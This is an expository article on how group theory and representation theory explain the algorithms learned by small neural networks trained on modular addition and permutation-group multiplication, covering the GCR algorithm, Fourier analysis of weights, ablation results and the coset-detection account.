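# How group theory explains neural networks trained on modular addition and group multiplication

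## Groups, the training task and the mathematics needed

Group-operation networks are small neural networks trained to fill in the multiplication table of a finite group. The best-known case is modular addition, where the network receives two whole numbers below n and has to output the remainder when their sum is divided by n. These networks serve as test cases in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out from a trained network's weights what computation it performs. Mathematicians have a complete description of the task, so researchers can compare what a network learned with the task's full mathematical structure.

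Researchers first found sine waves in networks trained to add modulo 113. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that these waves are one case of a pattern that covers every finite group, and later work has disputed, corrected and extended the proposal. The arguments depend on terms with exact definitions, and two small groups are enough to illustrate all of these terms.

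### Two groups

A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements a and b into an element ab of the same set. The operation must be associative, meaning that (ab)c = a(bc). The set must contain an identity element e such that ea = ae = a for every element a, and every a must have an inverse a⁻¹ such that aa⁻¹ = a⁻¹a = e.

The numbers 0 to 6 form a group under addition modulo 7, written Z₇. In this group, 5 + 4 = 2, the identity is 0, and the inverse of 3 is 4. The general group notation ab means a + b here. Z₇ is abelian, meaning that the order of the inputs does not matter (a + b = b + a).

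The second example, S₃, consists of the six permutations of three objects. These are the identity, the three swaps (1 2), (1 3) and (2 3), and two three-cycles. The three-cycle (1 2 3) sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and its inverse (1 3 2) reverses this. The product ab means "first b, then a". Order now matters, because (1 2)(1 3) is (1 3 2), while (1 3)(1 2) is (1 2 3). S₃ is the smallest group in which order matters. It is also the group of symmetries of an equilateral triangle. With the corners numbered 1 to 3, the three-cycles are the rotations by 120 and 240 degrees and the swaps are the three reflections.

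Most experiments use larger relatives of these two, such as addition modulo 113 and S₅, the 120 permutations of five objects.

### The task and the network

Given two group elements a and b, the network must predict their product ab. There are 49 such pairs for Z₇, 36 for S₃ and 14,400 for S₅. Each element has its own input unit, so the encoding contains no information about the group's structure. In Z₇, for example, the code for 3 is no closer to the code for 4 than to the code for 6. Any structure in the trained weights therefore comes from the multiplication table and the training procedure.

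Chughtai and colleagues' main network has one hidden layer. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, shorten its description by multiplying together the matrices that have no nonlinear step between them. Apart from a constant that they add for each answer c, one line remains:

score(c | a,b) = Σᵢ uᵢ(c) · ReLU(lᵢ(a) + rᵢ(b))

The sum runs over the hidden neurons i. Each neuron has a number lᵢ(a) for the left input and a number rᵢ(b) for the right input. The network adds the two and applies ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For each candidate answer c, it then multiplies the result by uᵢ(c). The candidate with the highest total is the network's answer. The left and right inputs have separate weights because the order of multiplication can matter in a group like S₃.

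Each of lᵢ, rᵢ and uᵢ is a list with one number per group element, so it is a function on the group. For Z₇, the graph of this function has seven points. Treating the lists as functions lets us apply group theory to the weights. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, treat each row of an embedding matrix as a function from the group to the real numbers, whereas people usually read the matrix by columns, each of which is the vector for one input. Chughtai and colleagues' network for S₅ has 128 hidden neurons, so it amounts to 384 functions with 120 values each.

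The nonlinear step is necessary. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sequential Group Composition* that no linear map turns the codes of the inputs (centred to have mean zero) into the code of their product. For scores, the reason is that a plain sum, score(c | a,b) = L(c,a) + R(c,b), cannot favour the correct answer on average. For fixed a, as b runs through the group, the correct answer ab takes each value exactly once, so the average of L(ab,a) over b equals the average of L(c,a) over all candidates c. The same holds for R with b fixed. Averaged over the whole table, the correct answer would therefore score the same as the average candidate, so it could not score highest for every pair.

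*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the square x² instead of ReLU, which makes the algebra tractable. Squaring l(a) + r(b) gives the cross term 2·l(a)·r(b), a product of a function of a and a function of b that a plain sum cannot produce.

Researchers usually train the network on part of the table and test it on the rest. Chughtai and colleagues, for example, trained on 40% of the entries. Networks trained this way show grokking, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) defines as delayed generalisation. The network fits its training pairs early but does badly on the test pairs for a long time before it gets those right as well.

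He and colleagues train on every entry of the table, so their theorems describe the form of the weights and do not address how a network learns to answer pairs outside its training set.

### Representations, irreps and characters

A representation of a group is a rule ρ that assigns each element g an invertible d × d matrix ρ(g) such that ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h) for all g and h. The number d is the representation's dimension. Chughtai and colleagues warn that in machine learning, "representation" usually means a network's internal activity instead.

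For Z₇, we can choose a whole number k, called the frequency, and assign to each x the rotation of the plane by the angle θ = 2πkx/7. As a matrix, this rotation has the rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ). Rotating by the angle for 5 and then by the angle for 4 is the same as rotating by the angle for 9. That has the same effect as the angle for 2, because seven steps of 1 make k full turns, so composing the rotations matches addition mod 7. At k = 1, each step of 1 moves a point a seventh of the way round the circle, and at k = 3 it moves the point three sevenths of the way.

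The matrices for S₃ come from the symmetries of an equilateral triangle with corner 1 at (1, 0) and corners 2 and 3 on the unit circle at 120 and 240 degrees. The three-cycle (1 2 3) becomes the rotation by 120 degrees, with rows (−1/2, −√3/2) and (√3/2, −1/2). The swap (2 3) becomes the reflection in the horizontal axis, with rows (1, 0) and (0, −1). The other four matrices are products of these two.

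S₃ also has two representations by single numbers. The trivial representation, which every group has, assigns 1 to everything. The sign representation assigns +1 to the identity and the three-cycles and −1 to the swaps. In general the sign of a permutation is +1 if an even number of swaps produces it and −1 if an odd number does. (Stander and colleagues write that the number of swaps itself is fixed. Only its parity is, since swapping the same two objects twice adds two swaps and changes nothing.)

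A representation is faithful if it assigns different matrices to different elements. The rotation representation of Z₇ with frequency k is faithful for every k from 1 to 6, because 7 is prime. For the numbers modulo 6, the representation with frequency 2 is not faithful, because 3 steps make one full turn and so 3 gets the same matrix as 0. The triangle representation of S₃ is faithful, but the sign representation is not, because it assigns 1 to both the identity and the three-cycles.

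An irreducible representation, or irrep, is one that does not split into smaller ones, meaning that no subspace other than zero and the whole space is mapped to itself by every matrix. Stander and colleagues give an example of a representation that does split. S₃ acts on vectors (x, y, z) by shuffling the three entries, which gives a representation by 3 × 3 matrices. Every vector of the form (x, x, x) stays fixed, so a trivial representation splits off. The vectors whose entries add up to zero form the remaining plane, where S₃ acts as the symmetries of a triangle. This triangle representation is irreducible because the 120-degree rotation moves every line through the centre. Any representation of a finite group can be split into irreps in this way, and a finite group has only finitely many irreps if those that differ only by a change of coordinates are counted as the same.

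Some confusion between papers arises because Chughtai and colleagues mostly use real irreps, while He and colleagues use complex ones. Over the real numbers, a rotation of the plane by 2πk/7 keeps no line in place and is irreducible. Over the complex numbers, it splits into the one-dimensional rules x ↦ e^(2πikx/7) and x ↦ e^(−2πikx/7). The counting formulas below require complex irreps, whose squared dimensions add up to the number of group elements. Z₇ has seven complex irreps of dimension 1, so the sum is 7. Its real irreps are the trivial one and three kinds of rotation, which would give 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. The trivial, sign and triangle irreps of S₃ are irreducible over both the real and complex numbers, and their sum is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6.

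Abelian groups have only one-dimensional complex irreps, but a non-abelian group like S₃ must have at least one larger irrep. A one-dimensional representation assigns each element a single number, and numbers commute, so ab and ba get the same value even when they are different elements. Distinguishing them requires larger matrices.

The character of a representation is the trace of its matrix, χ_ρ(g) = tr ρ(g), which is the sum of the diagonal entries. It doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, and it is the same for g and hgh⁻¹. The real rotation of frequency k has character 2cos(2πkx/7). The triangle representation has character 2 at the identity. Its character is 0 at each swap, because a reflection fixes one direction and reverses another, and −1 at each three-cycle, because a rotation by 120° has trace 2cos 120°.

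The fact that a character is largest at the identity recurs throughout the literature on these networks. Some power of every element g is the identity, so the d eigenvalues of ρ(g) are roots of unity, and their sum, the character, cannot exceed d in size. It equals d only when ρ(g) is the identity matrix. In a faithful representation this happens only at e, while in the sign representation it also happens at the three-cycles.

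### Subgroups and cosets

A subgroup is a subset that is itself a group under the same operation. Its size always divides the size of the whole group. Z₇ has a prime number of elements, so its only subgroups are {0} and itself. S₃ has four subgroups besides {e} and itself. One contains the identity and the two three-cycles, which are the rotations of the triangle. Each of the other three consists of the identity and one swap, and its subscript is the object the swap leaves in place: H₃ = {e, (1 2)}, H₂ = {e, (1 3)} and H₁ = {e, (2 3)}.

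Multiplying every element of a subgroup H by a fixed element g gives a left coset gH if g is on the left and a right coset Hg if g is on the right. The left cosets of H divide the group into non-overlapping sets of equal size, and so do the right cosets. The left cosets of H₃ sort the six permutations by where they send object 3. For example, both members of (1 3)H₃ = {(1 3), (1 2 3)} send object 3 to place 1. The right cosets sort them by which object they send to place 3. Both members of H₃(1 3) = {(1 3), (1 3 2)} send object 1 to place 3.

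The subgroup of rotations has the same left and right cosets, namely the rotations and the swaps. A subgroup whose left and right cosets coincide is called normal. For a normal subgroup, the cosets of a and b determine the coset of ab, just as knowing whether two numbers are odd or even determines whether their sum is. H₃ is not normal, and knowing where a and b each send object 3 is not always enough to know where ab sends it. The product ab applies b first, and if b moves object 3 to another position, a's coset does not determine where a sends it from there.

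Conjugate subgroups offer a way round this. The conjugate of H by g is the subgroup gHg⁻¹, and for permutations, conjugation renames the objects. Conjugating H₃ by (1 3) exchanges the names 1 and 3, which turns the swap (1 2) into (2 3) and H₃ into H₁. Conjugate subgroups share a coset, because gH = (gHg⁻¹)g. For example, {(1 3), (1 2 3)}, the set of permutations that send 3 to 1, is both a left coset of H₃ and a right coset of H₁. Stander and colleagues base their account of trained networks on such shared cosets. In an abelian group, ghg⁻¹ = h, so every subgroup is conjugate only to itself.

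### The Fourier transform on a group

The group Fourier transform rewrites a function on a group as a sum of matrix entries of its irreps. In He and colleagues' convention, the coefficient of a function f at an irrep ρ of dimension d_ρ is itself a d_ρ × d_ρ matrix,

f̂(ρ) = (1/|G|) Σ_g f(g) ρ(g⁻¹),

where |G| is the number of elements, and the coefficients give back the function through

f(g) = Σ_ρ d_ρ tr( f̂(ρ) ρ(g) ).

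Other papers put the factor 1/|G| or the inverse in the other line, which makes no substantive difference. For the numbers modulo n, every irrep assigns a single complex number to each element, and the two lines become the ordinary discrete Fourier transform. The transform is always a change of coordinates, so it loses no information. On S₃, it turns six function values into 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 coefficients.

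On Z₇ there is a coefficient for each k from 0 to 6, and the frequencies k and 7 − k (which is −k modulo 7) are complex conjugates of each other. Network weights are real numbers. For a real function the coefficient at −k has to be the complex conjugate of the coefficient at k, since otherwise the imaginary parts would not cancel. The two terms then add up to a single wave:

f(x) = f̂(0) + Σₖ₌₁³ 2|f̂(k)| cos(2πkx/7 + φₖ)

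Here φₖ is the phase of the coefficient, which shifts the wave sideways. One constant, three amplitudes and three phases again make seven numbers. When a paper reports that a neuron has frequency k, k stands for the pair k and −k. Z₇ thus has three nonzero frequencies, and the numbers modulo 113 have 56. If n is even, the frequency n/2 is its own partner. Its wave alternates between +1 and −1, and it has a sign instead of a free phase.

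The function that matters most for the task equals 1 at the identity and 0 everywhere else. In the formula for its coefficients only the term g = e survives, so every coefficient is the identity matrix divided by |G|, and the inversion formula turns it into a sum of characters. Now put abc⁻¹ in place of g. This product is the identity exactly when c = ab. Writing 1[ab=c] for the number that is 1 when c is the right answer and 0 when it is not, one gets

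1[ab=c] = (1/|G|) Σ_ρ d_ρ χ_ρ(abc⁻¹).

The left side is the multiplication table of the group. The right side builds it from characters alone. For S₃ one can check the identity by hand:

| | identity | each swap | each three-cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| trivial, 1 × χ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| sign, 1 × χ | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| triangle, 2 × χ | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| sum | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing by 6 gives 1 for the right answer and 0 for the five wrong ones. For Z₇ the same formula is (1 + 2cos θ + 2cos 2θ + 2cos 3θ)/7, with θ = 2π(a+b−c)/7. When c is the right answer, each cosine is 1, so the total is 1. For any wrong answer, the three cosines add up to −1/2, so the total is 0.

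The exact table needs every term, but a network only has to give the right answer the highest score, and a few terms can be enough for that. With only the triangle row of the S₃ table, the scores are 4, 0 and −2, so the right answer still scores highest. With only the sign row, it ties with two others. On Z₇ a single frequency is enough: with k = 1, the right answer gets 2cos 0 = 2 and the next-highest answers get 2cos(2π/7), about 1.25. Adding more frequencies widens the gap, because all the waves peak at the right answer but take different values elsewhere.

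Researchers use the Plancherel theorem to measure how much of a weight vector lies in a given irrep. The theorem states that the sum of a function's squared values divides exactly among the irreps. A vector of independent random numbers with mean zero has an expected share of d_ρ²/|G| in each irrep ρ. On S₅, whose irreps have dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, the expected share is under 1% for the sign irrep, about 13% for each four-dimensional irrep and 30% for the six-dimensional one. A function that equals 1 at a single element and 0 elsewhere has the same shares, so a network could store the multiplication table in a form that is as spread out across the irreps as noise. Other functions are much more concentrated. For example, the function on S₃ that equals 1 for the permutations sending 3 to 1, and 0 for the rest, has a third of its total in the trivial irrep, two thirds in the two-dimensional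 irrep and nothing in the sign irrep.

Such concentration can hold for each neuron without holding for the network as a whole, since a hundred neurons with one irrep each could together cover every irrep of the group. *Math for AI safety* (2026) states that trained networks use only a subset of the irreps, and that researchers still discover which subset only after training.

Every function on a group can be expanded in irreps, including a randomly initialised weight vector. Writing trained weights as a sum of sine waves or matrix entries is therefore only a change of coordinates. The expansion is evidence about what the network learned only if very few of its terms are enough to describe the weights.

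## What the trained weights show: sine waves and matrices

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues found this kind of concentration in a small network they had trained to add modulo 113. Of the 56 nonzero frequencies, only six were more than negligible in the network's embeddings, and the later layers made significant use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. They then worked out what the network did with these waves, and the work on other groups started from their account.

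### A transformer that adds modulo 113

The network was a transformer, which reads a sequence of symbols and moves information between positions by a step called attention. It had one layer, with four attention heads followed by 512 ReLU neurons. It read "a b =" and gave its answer at the equals sign. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs. It fitted those pairs quickly but took about 10,000 epochs to get the test pairs right.

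The algorithm they read from the weights works separately for each frequency k. With w = 2πk/113, it has four steps:

1. The embedding turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these into waves that depend only on the sum: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output weights turn these two waves into a score for each candidate c: cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
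4. The network adds up these scores over its key frequencies.

Each wave in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

The clearest evidence comes from the matrix that maps the 512 neurons to the 113 scores. Its rank could have been 113, but ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, describe it with a residual below 0.55% of its size. Each direction corresponds to a weighted sum of the neurons, which should be one of the two waves in step 2. For the cosine at frequency 14, the weighted sum was close to 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb); the formula requires coefficients of equal size and opposite sign. In all ten cases, a single wave in a+b explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the weighted sum's variance. A sum of the five waves from step 3, with only five adjustable numbers, explains 95% of the variance in the roughly 1.4 million scores.

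Most individual neurons are also simple. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic expression in the sines and cosines of one frequency explains more than 85% of the variance. The 44 neurons that belong to frequency 14 affect the scores almost entirely through waves of that frequency.

Weights can contain a wave that the rest of the network doesn't use, such as the sixth frequency in the embeddings. Nanda and colleagues therefore also used ablation, which means deleting a component and measuring how much worse the network does. They measured this by the loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the right answer. Guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73, and the trained network had a test loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while deleting any other frequency did no harm.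 Deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the remainder was noise that slightly hurt the network. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' output raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.

These ablations also made it possible to follow the algorithm during training. The restricted loss is computed with only the key frequencies kept. The excluded loss is computed on the training pairs with those frequencies removed, so it measures how well the network does by memorisation alone. Up to about epoch 1,400 the network memorised. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall while the ordinary test loss stayed flat, so the network was coming to rely on the waves before its test answers improved. The test loss dropped only in a third phase, up to about epoch 14,000, when weight decay, a part of the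 training rule that continually shrinks all weights, removed the memorised solution. The apparently sudden generalisation in grokking thus came after a long, gradual change in the weights.

### Why several frequencies are needed

A single frequency already gives the right answer the highest score, but the network used five because they give it a larger lead, meaning the score of the right answer minus the score of the best wrong one. In the table, every wave has height 1, so each wave is half the character of the corresponding rotation.

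| modulus | frequencies | lead of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 7 | 1, 2 | 1.60 |
| 7 | 1, 2, 3 | 3.5 |
| 113 | any single one | 0.0015 |
| 113 | 14, 35 | 0.045 |
| 113 | 14, 35, 52 | 0.53 |
| 113 | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 2.41 |

Modulo 7, the nearest wrong answer is 1/7 of a turn from the right one, and cos(2π/7) is 0.62. Modulo 113, it is 1/113 of a turn away, and the cosine is 0.9985. Because 113 is prime, changing the frequency k does not widen this gap and only changes which wrong answers are nearest.

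A second frequency helps because its close competitors are different answers. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, since 14 × 8 = 112 is one step short of a full turn. With k = 35 the same answer scores −0.990, and the sum of the two waves is close to zero there. An answer that is off by 16 does well on both, with 0.994 and 0.961, and it limits the lead of the pair to 0.045. Frequency 52 gives that answer −0.65. (Nanda and colleagues print −0.56, a slip that does not affect their argument.)

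Multiplying all the scores by a constant can make any lead as large as needed, but this requires larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. Because the network turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, the right answer needs a lead of 6.9 to be 1,000 times as probable as its nearest competitor. A single wave would need a height of about 4,500 to produce that lead. With the network's five frequencies, a height of 2.9 each is enough.

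This explains why the network benefits from several frequencies, but not why it uses 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 in particular. In Nanda and colleagues' four other runs of the same set-up, each network used three or four frequencies, and the set differed from run to run.

### The GCR algorithm

The trigonometric description has no direct counterpart for a group like S₅, whose 120 permutations have no natural order around a circle. Chughtai and colleagues proposed an algorithm that works for every finite group and called it group composition via representations, or GCR. Given an irrep ρ, it has three steps:

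1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them. Because ρ is a representation, the result is ρ(ab).
3. For each candidate c, multiply by ρ(c⁻¹) and take the trace. The result is the character χ_ρ(abc⁻¹), and this is the score of c.

Characters reach their maximum at the identity, so no wrong answer can score higher than the right one, and if ρ is faithful, every wrong answer scores lower.

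S₃ and its triangle representation give a small example. Let a be the swap (2 3) and b the three-cycle (1 2 3), so that ab is the swap (1 3). Step 1 looks up the reflection with rows (1, 0) and (0, −1) and the rotation with rows (−1/2, −√3/2) and (√3/2, −1/2). Their product has rows (−1/2, −√3/2) and (−√3/2, 1/2), which is the reflection for (1 3). In step 3, the candidate (1 3) scores 2, because a reflection times itself is the identity matrix. The two other swaps score −1, and the identity and the three-cycles score 0, so the right answer leads by 2.

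The trace in step 3 multiplies each entry of ρ(ab) by one entry of ρ(c⁻¹) and adds the products. The entries of ρ(c⁻¹) are fixed for each c, so the output weights can store them and the step is linear. The lookup in step 1 is also linear because each group element has its own input unit. The network needs its nonlinearity only for step 2, where it multiplies one activation by another.

A network can run the algorithm for several irreps at once and add the scores. Even an irrep that cannot solve the task alone may help. In the S₃ example, the sign representation gives +1 to all three swaps and −1 to the other candidates. Adding these scores to those from the triangle gives 3 for the right answer, 0 for the two other swaps and −1 for the rest, so the right answer's lead over the next-best candidate grows from 2 to 3.

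For addition modulo n, the GCR algorithm becomes the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found:

| step | any finite group | addition modulo n, with w = 2πk/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ρ(a) and ρ(b) | rotations with entries ±sin and cos of wa and wb |
| 2 | ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab) | the angle-addition formulas for cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) |
| 3 | χ_ρ(abc⁻¹) | 2cos(w(a+b−c)) |

In the trigonometric account, sine and cosine are separate functions linked by identities. Representation theory makes them entries of one matrix, and the identities follow from the single equation ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). A key frequency is a key representation of a cyclic group. Because the same description applies to every finite group, researchers can derive what to look for in a network before examining it. For S₅, the candidates are its six nontrivial irreps.

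### A network trained on S₅

Chughtai and colleagues tested the algorithm on their 128-neuron network for S₅, which has no attention and which they trained for 250,000 epochs.

They first compared the scores with the characters, which requires no access to the weights. The correlation was 0.509 with the character of the sign irrep, 0.767 with that of the standard irrep, and zero with the other four. The standard irrep is the four-dimensional analogue of the triangle representation and permutes five coordinates that add up to zero. Characters of different irreps are orthogonal, so the squares of the two correlations add up to the share of the scores' variance that the two characters explain together, which is 84.8%. Replacing the scores with this two-character fit reduced the test loss by 70%.

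The standard irrep gives the right answer the highest score, and the sign irrep widens its lead. The standard character of a permutation is the number of objects it leaves in place, minus 1. It is 4 at the identity and 2 at each of the ten swaps, so the ten wrong answers that differ from the right one by a single swap score only 2 below it. The sign irrep gives all ten a lower score than the right answer. If it has at least half the weight of the standard irrep, the lead grows from 2 to 3, and the closest wrong answers are then those that differ by a three-cycle.

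The weights contain the same two irreps. The standard irrep accounts for 93.0% of each of the two input matrices and the sign irrep for 6.95%, compared with an expected 13% and 1% or so for random weights. In the output matrix, the shares are 84.5% and 9.58%, with about 6% left over. Each matrix could have had rank 120, but apart from that remainder, 17 dimensions are enough to describe it, 16 for the entries of the standard irrep's 4 × 4 matrices and one for the sign irrep's only entry.

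The 17-dimensional subspace is evidence for group theory because it coincides with two of the irreps, whereas a generic subspace of that size would cut across all of them. Its low rank alone is not evidence, because the network computes its input weights as products of two matrices, and Chughtai and colleagues note that this design favours low-rank solutions. The same way of counting dimensions gives the rank that Nanda and colleagues found. The four entries of a rotation matrix contain only two independent functions, a cosine and a sine, so five frequencies give ten dimensions.

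The neurons also divide by irrep. Seven carry only the sign irrep, 119 carry only the standard irrep, and two never become active. The GCR algorithm doesn't require this division, since a neuron could mix irreps and the output weights could separate them again. He and colleagues have since proved that an idealised form of training almost surely drives every neuron to a single irrep in networks that square their inputs instead of applying ReLU.

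Chughtai and colleagues also used ablations to test which parts of its activations the network uses. They split each neuron's activation, as a function of a and b, into parts made of the entries of ρ(a), of ρ(b) and of ρ(ab), plus a remainder. If the network follows the algorithm, only the ρ(ab) part should affect the scores.

| change to the S₅ network | loss |
|---|---|
| none | 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ |
| remove the sign ρ(ab) directions | 0.0009 |
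| remove the standard ρ(ab) directions | 7.55 |
| replace the neurons by exact entries of ρ(ab) | 7.00 × 10⁻⁷ |
| guess evenly among 120 answers | 4.79 |

Removing the ρ(a) and ρ(b) parts or the remainder made no difference. Without the standard ρ(ab) part, the network did worse than guessing. Without the sign part, its loss remained small, as expected if the faithful standard irrep is enough to identify the correct answer and the sign irrep increases that answer's margin over the others.

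The network chosen for this analysis fits the theory unusually well. Chughtai and colleagues list four S₅ runs with this architecture. In one of them the characters of the key representations also explain 84.8% of the variance of the scores, but in the other three they explain between 39% and 60%. For addition modulo 113, the figure is 93% to 98%. The researchers attribute the poorer fits to by-products of the ReLU step that end up in the scores, and they suspect that cyclic networks are less affected because sine waves have special orthogonality properties. They do not regard the poor fits as evidence against the algorithm, but a description that misses half of the variance of the scores is an incomplete account of what the network computes, even where the missing half does not change its answers.

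### The missing multiplication step

Chughtai and colleagues could follow the multiplication from start to finish only for the sign irrep. Let s and t be the signs of a and b, each either +1 or −1. The seven sign neurons compute, up to scale, one of four functions: ReLU(s+t), ReLU(−s−t), ReLU(s−t) and ReLU(t−s). The first two add up to |s+t|, which is 2 if the signs agree and 0 if they differ. The other two add up to |s−t|, which is 0 if they agree and 2 if they differ. Subtracting gives

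|s+t| − |s−t| = 2st,

which is twice the sign of ab. (The formula in the paper adds all four terms, which would give 2 for every input. The network's output weights do have the minus signs.) The trick relies on s and t having only two possible values. It does not multiply arbitrary numbers.

For the standard irrep, the network would have to obtain the 16 entries of a 4 × 4 matrix product, each of which is a sum of four products. Chughtai and colleagues offer a conjecture. In suitable coordinates most entries of their matrices are −1, 0 or 1, and for such numbers

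xy = ReLU(|x+y|−1) − ReLU(|x−y|−1).

This formula is correct, but the network probably doesn't use it. The formula subtracts 1 inside each ReLU, and the network's hidden layer has no such constants. It also takes four neurons per product, because each of its two terms has the form ReLU(|u|−1), which takes two neurons to compute as ReLU(u−1) + ReLU(−u−1). The 64 products would therefore take 256 neurons, but the network has only 119 for this irrep. The researchers expected the network to use a more efficient method and mentioned Strassen's algorithm, which multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 products, but at four neurons each these would still take 196 neurons. They did not identify any such method in the weights.

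The direct evidence for multiplication is that the neurons' activations contain ρ(ab). In the standard neurons, the ρ(ab) directions account for only 11.3% of the variance, compared with 39.6% for the ρ(a) directions, 37.1% for the ρ(b) directions and 12.1% elsewhere. The ablations show that the small ρ(ab) part is what the output depends on, but they cannot show how it arises.

A neuron can also have a ρ(ab) part without the network multiplying matrices. Suppose the neuron's left weights l and right weights r are both combinations of the entries of the same irrep ρ, and its nonlinear step produces some amount of the product l(a)·r(b), as squaring does. This is a product of two numbers, but averaging it over all pairs (a, b) with the same ab gives a function of ab that is also a combination of the entries of ρ. Unless that function is zero, the neuron has a ρ(ab) part.

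Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the standard matrices ρ(ab) from the activations, with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸. They first projected the activations onto the space spanned by the entries of ρ(ab). Within that space, a change of coordinates yields the matrices whenever the neurons together cover all 16 dimensions. The result therefore shows only that every entry is available to the output weights, and any mechanism that made the entries available would produce the same result.

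The account of modular addition had the same gap. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, attention produces some of the products in step 2. At the equals sign, each attention head takes a weighted average of information from a and b. The weights vary as waves in all four heads, so multiplying them by the embeddings gives products of waves. In two of the heads, however, the waves are opposite and cancel, so only the other two heads contribute products, and these cover only the frequencies 35 and 52. For the other three key frequencies, the products have to come from the ReLU neurons. Nanda and colleagues showed that the neurons' activations have the right form but didn't explain how ReLU produces it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) makes this criticism and proposes that the neurons together carry out a numerical integration.

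For general groups, Wu and colleagues likewise write that the GCR account treats the ReLU step as a black box, and they later described how the neurons of one irrep work together. Stander and colleagues trained the same architecture on S₅ and found no evidence of matrix multiplication outside the sign irrep. They argued that most of the evidence for GCR is equally consistent with neurons that detect cosets.

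## Interventions and the rival explanation by cosets

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆ (the 720 permutations of six objects) and looked at each neuron's values before the ReLU step. In one neuron, these took only a few distinct values, each corresponding to one coset of a 20-element subgroup of S₅. Almost every other neuron had the same property, though often with a different subgroup. The researchers concluded that the networks find ab by testing which cosets it lies in.

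### Neurons that test for a coset

The simplest case uses A₅, the subgroup of even permutations, whose two cosets are the even and the odd permutations. The sign neurons in Chughtai and colleagues' network test for these cosets. One that computes ReLU(s−t), where s and t are the signs of a and b, gives a positive output only if a is even and b is odd. (The text of Stander and colleagues' paper has a and b the wrong way round here, but its diagram is right.)

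A positive output therefore guarantees that ab is odd. An output of zero is less informative, because ab is even in two of the three combinations that produce it and odd in the third. A second neuron with both inputs reversed is positive for that third combination, and every network that Stander and colleagues trained had at least two sign neurons. The two explanations don't differ here, since the sign irrep and the cosets of A₅ contain the same information.

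The sign only halves the number of candidates, and A₅ is the only normal subgroup of S₅ apart from {e} and S₅. For every other subgroup, the networks use the cosets that conjugate subgroups share. Let Hᵢ be the subgroup of 24 permutations that leave object i in place. Stander and colleagues describe a neuron that uses H₁ for a and H₅ for b. Its left input depends only on which object a sends to place 1, and its right input depends only on where b sends object 5.

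| i | left input if a sends i to 1 | right input if b sends 5 to i |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

The product ab sends 5 to 1 exactly when b sends 5 to some i and a sends the same i to 1. In that case both inputs come from the same row and cancel, and in all other cases they add up to something other than zero. The neuron thus tests whether ab belongs to the set of permutations that send 5 to 1, which is both a right coset of H₁ and a left coset of H₅. (Stander and colleagues' worked examples multiply in the opposite order, so they describe this set as the permutations that send 1 to 5.)

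Of the 25 combinations of a left and a right input, five add up to zero, ten to a positive number and ten to a negative one. After ReLU, a positive output means that ab does not send 5 to 1, while an output of zero doesn't settle whether it does. As with the sign, a second neuron with both inputs negated responds to the ten negative combinations. The two outputs add up to the absolute value of the sum, which is zero only when ab lies in the coset.

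There are 25 such tests, one for each choice of an object and a place. Every permutation of five objects belongs to exactly five of the 25 cosets, which together identify it by specifying where each object goes. Whenever a test gives a positive output, the output weights lower the scores of the candidates in its coset relative to the others. The right answer lies only in cosets whose tests give zero, so it loses nothing. A wrong answer sends at least two objects to the wrong places, so it loses points on at least two tests. If each test gave exactly 0 or 1, a candidate's score would be minus the number of objects that it sends to a different place than ab does.

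Other subgroups can also be used to identify a permutation. The permutations that belong to every conjugate of a subgroup form a normal subgroup, which in S₅ can only be {e}, A₅ or S₅. For any proper subgroup other than A₅, it is {e}, so the cosets of its conjugates together single out one permutation. The 20-element subgroup F₂₀ has six conjugates and so gives 36 tests. Every network had at least a few neurons for the subgroups Hᵢ, and many networks mixed several kinds of subgroup, some of which appeared in only one or two neurons.

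### How closely the weights follow cosets

To decide which subgroup a neuron belongs to, Stander and colleagues define the coset concentration of a function f on the group as

C_H(f) = Σ_{gH} Var(f restricted to gH) / Var(f),

where the sum runs over the cosets of H. It is zero if f is constant on each coset. Two extreme cases show how to read the scale. If H is {e}, every coset has a single element and C_H is zero for any function, so a search has to leave this subgroup out. If H is the whole group, there is only one coset and C_H is 1 for any function. A value below 1 therefore means that some smaller subgroup does better than not dividing the group at all. This is a stricter condition than it may seem, because the formula adds the variances of the cosets and does not average them. A list of independent random numbers would score about 2 for A₅ and nearly 5 for H₁.

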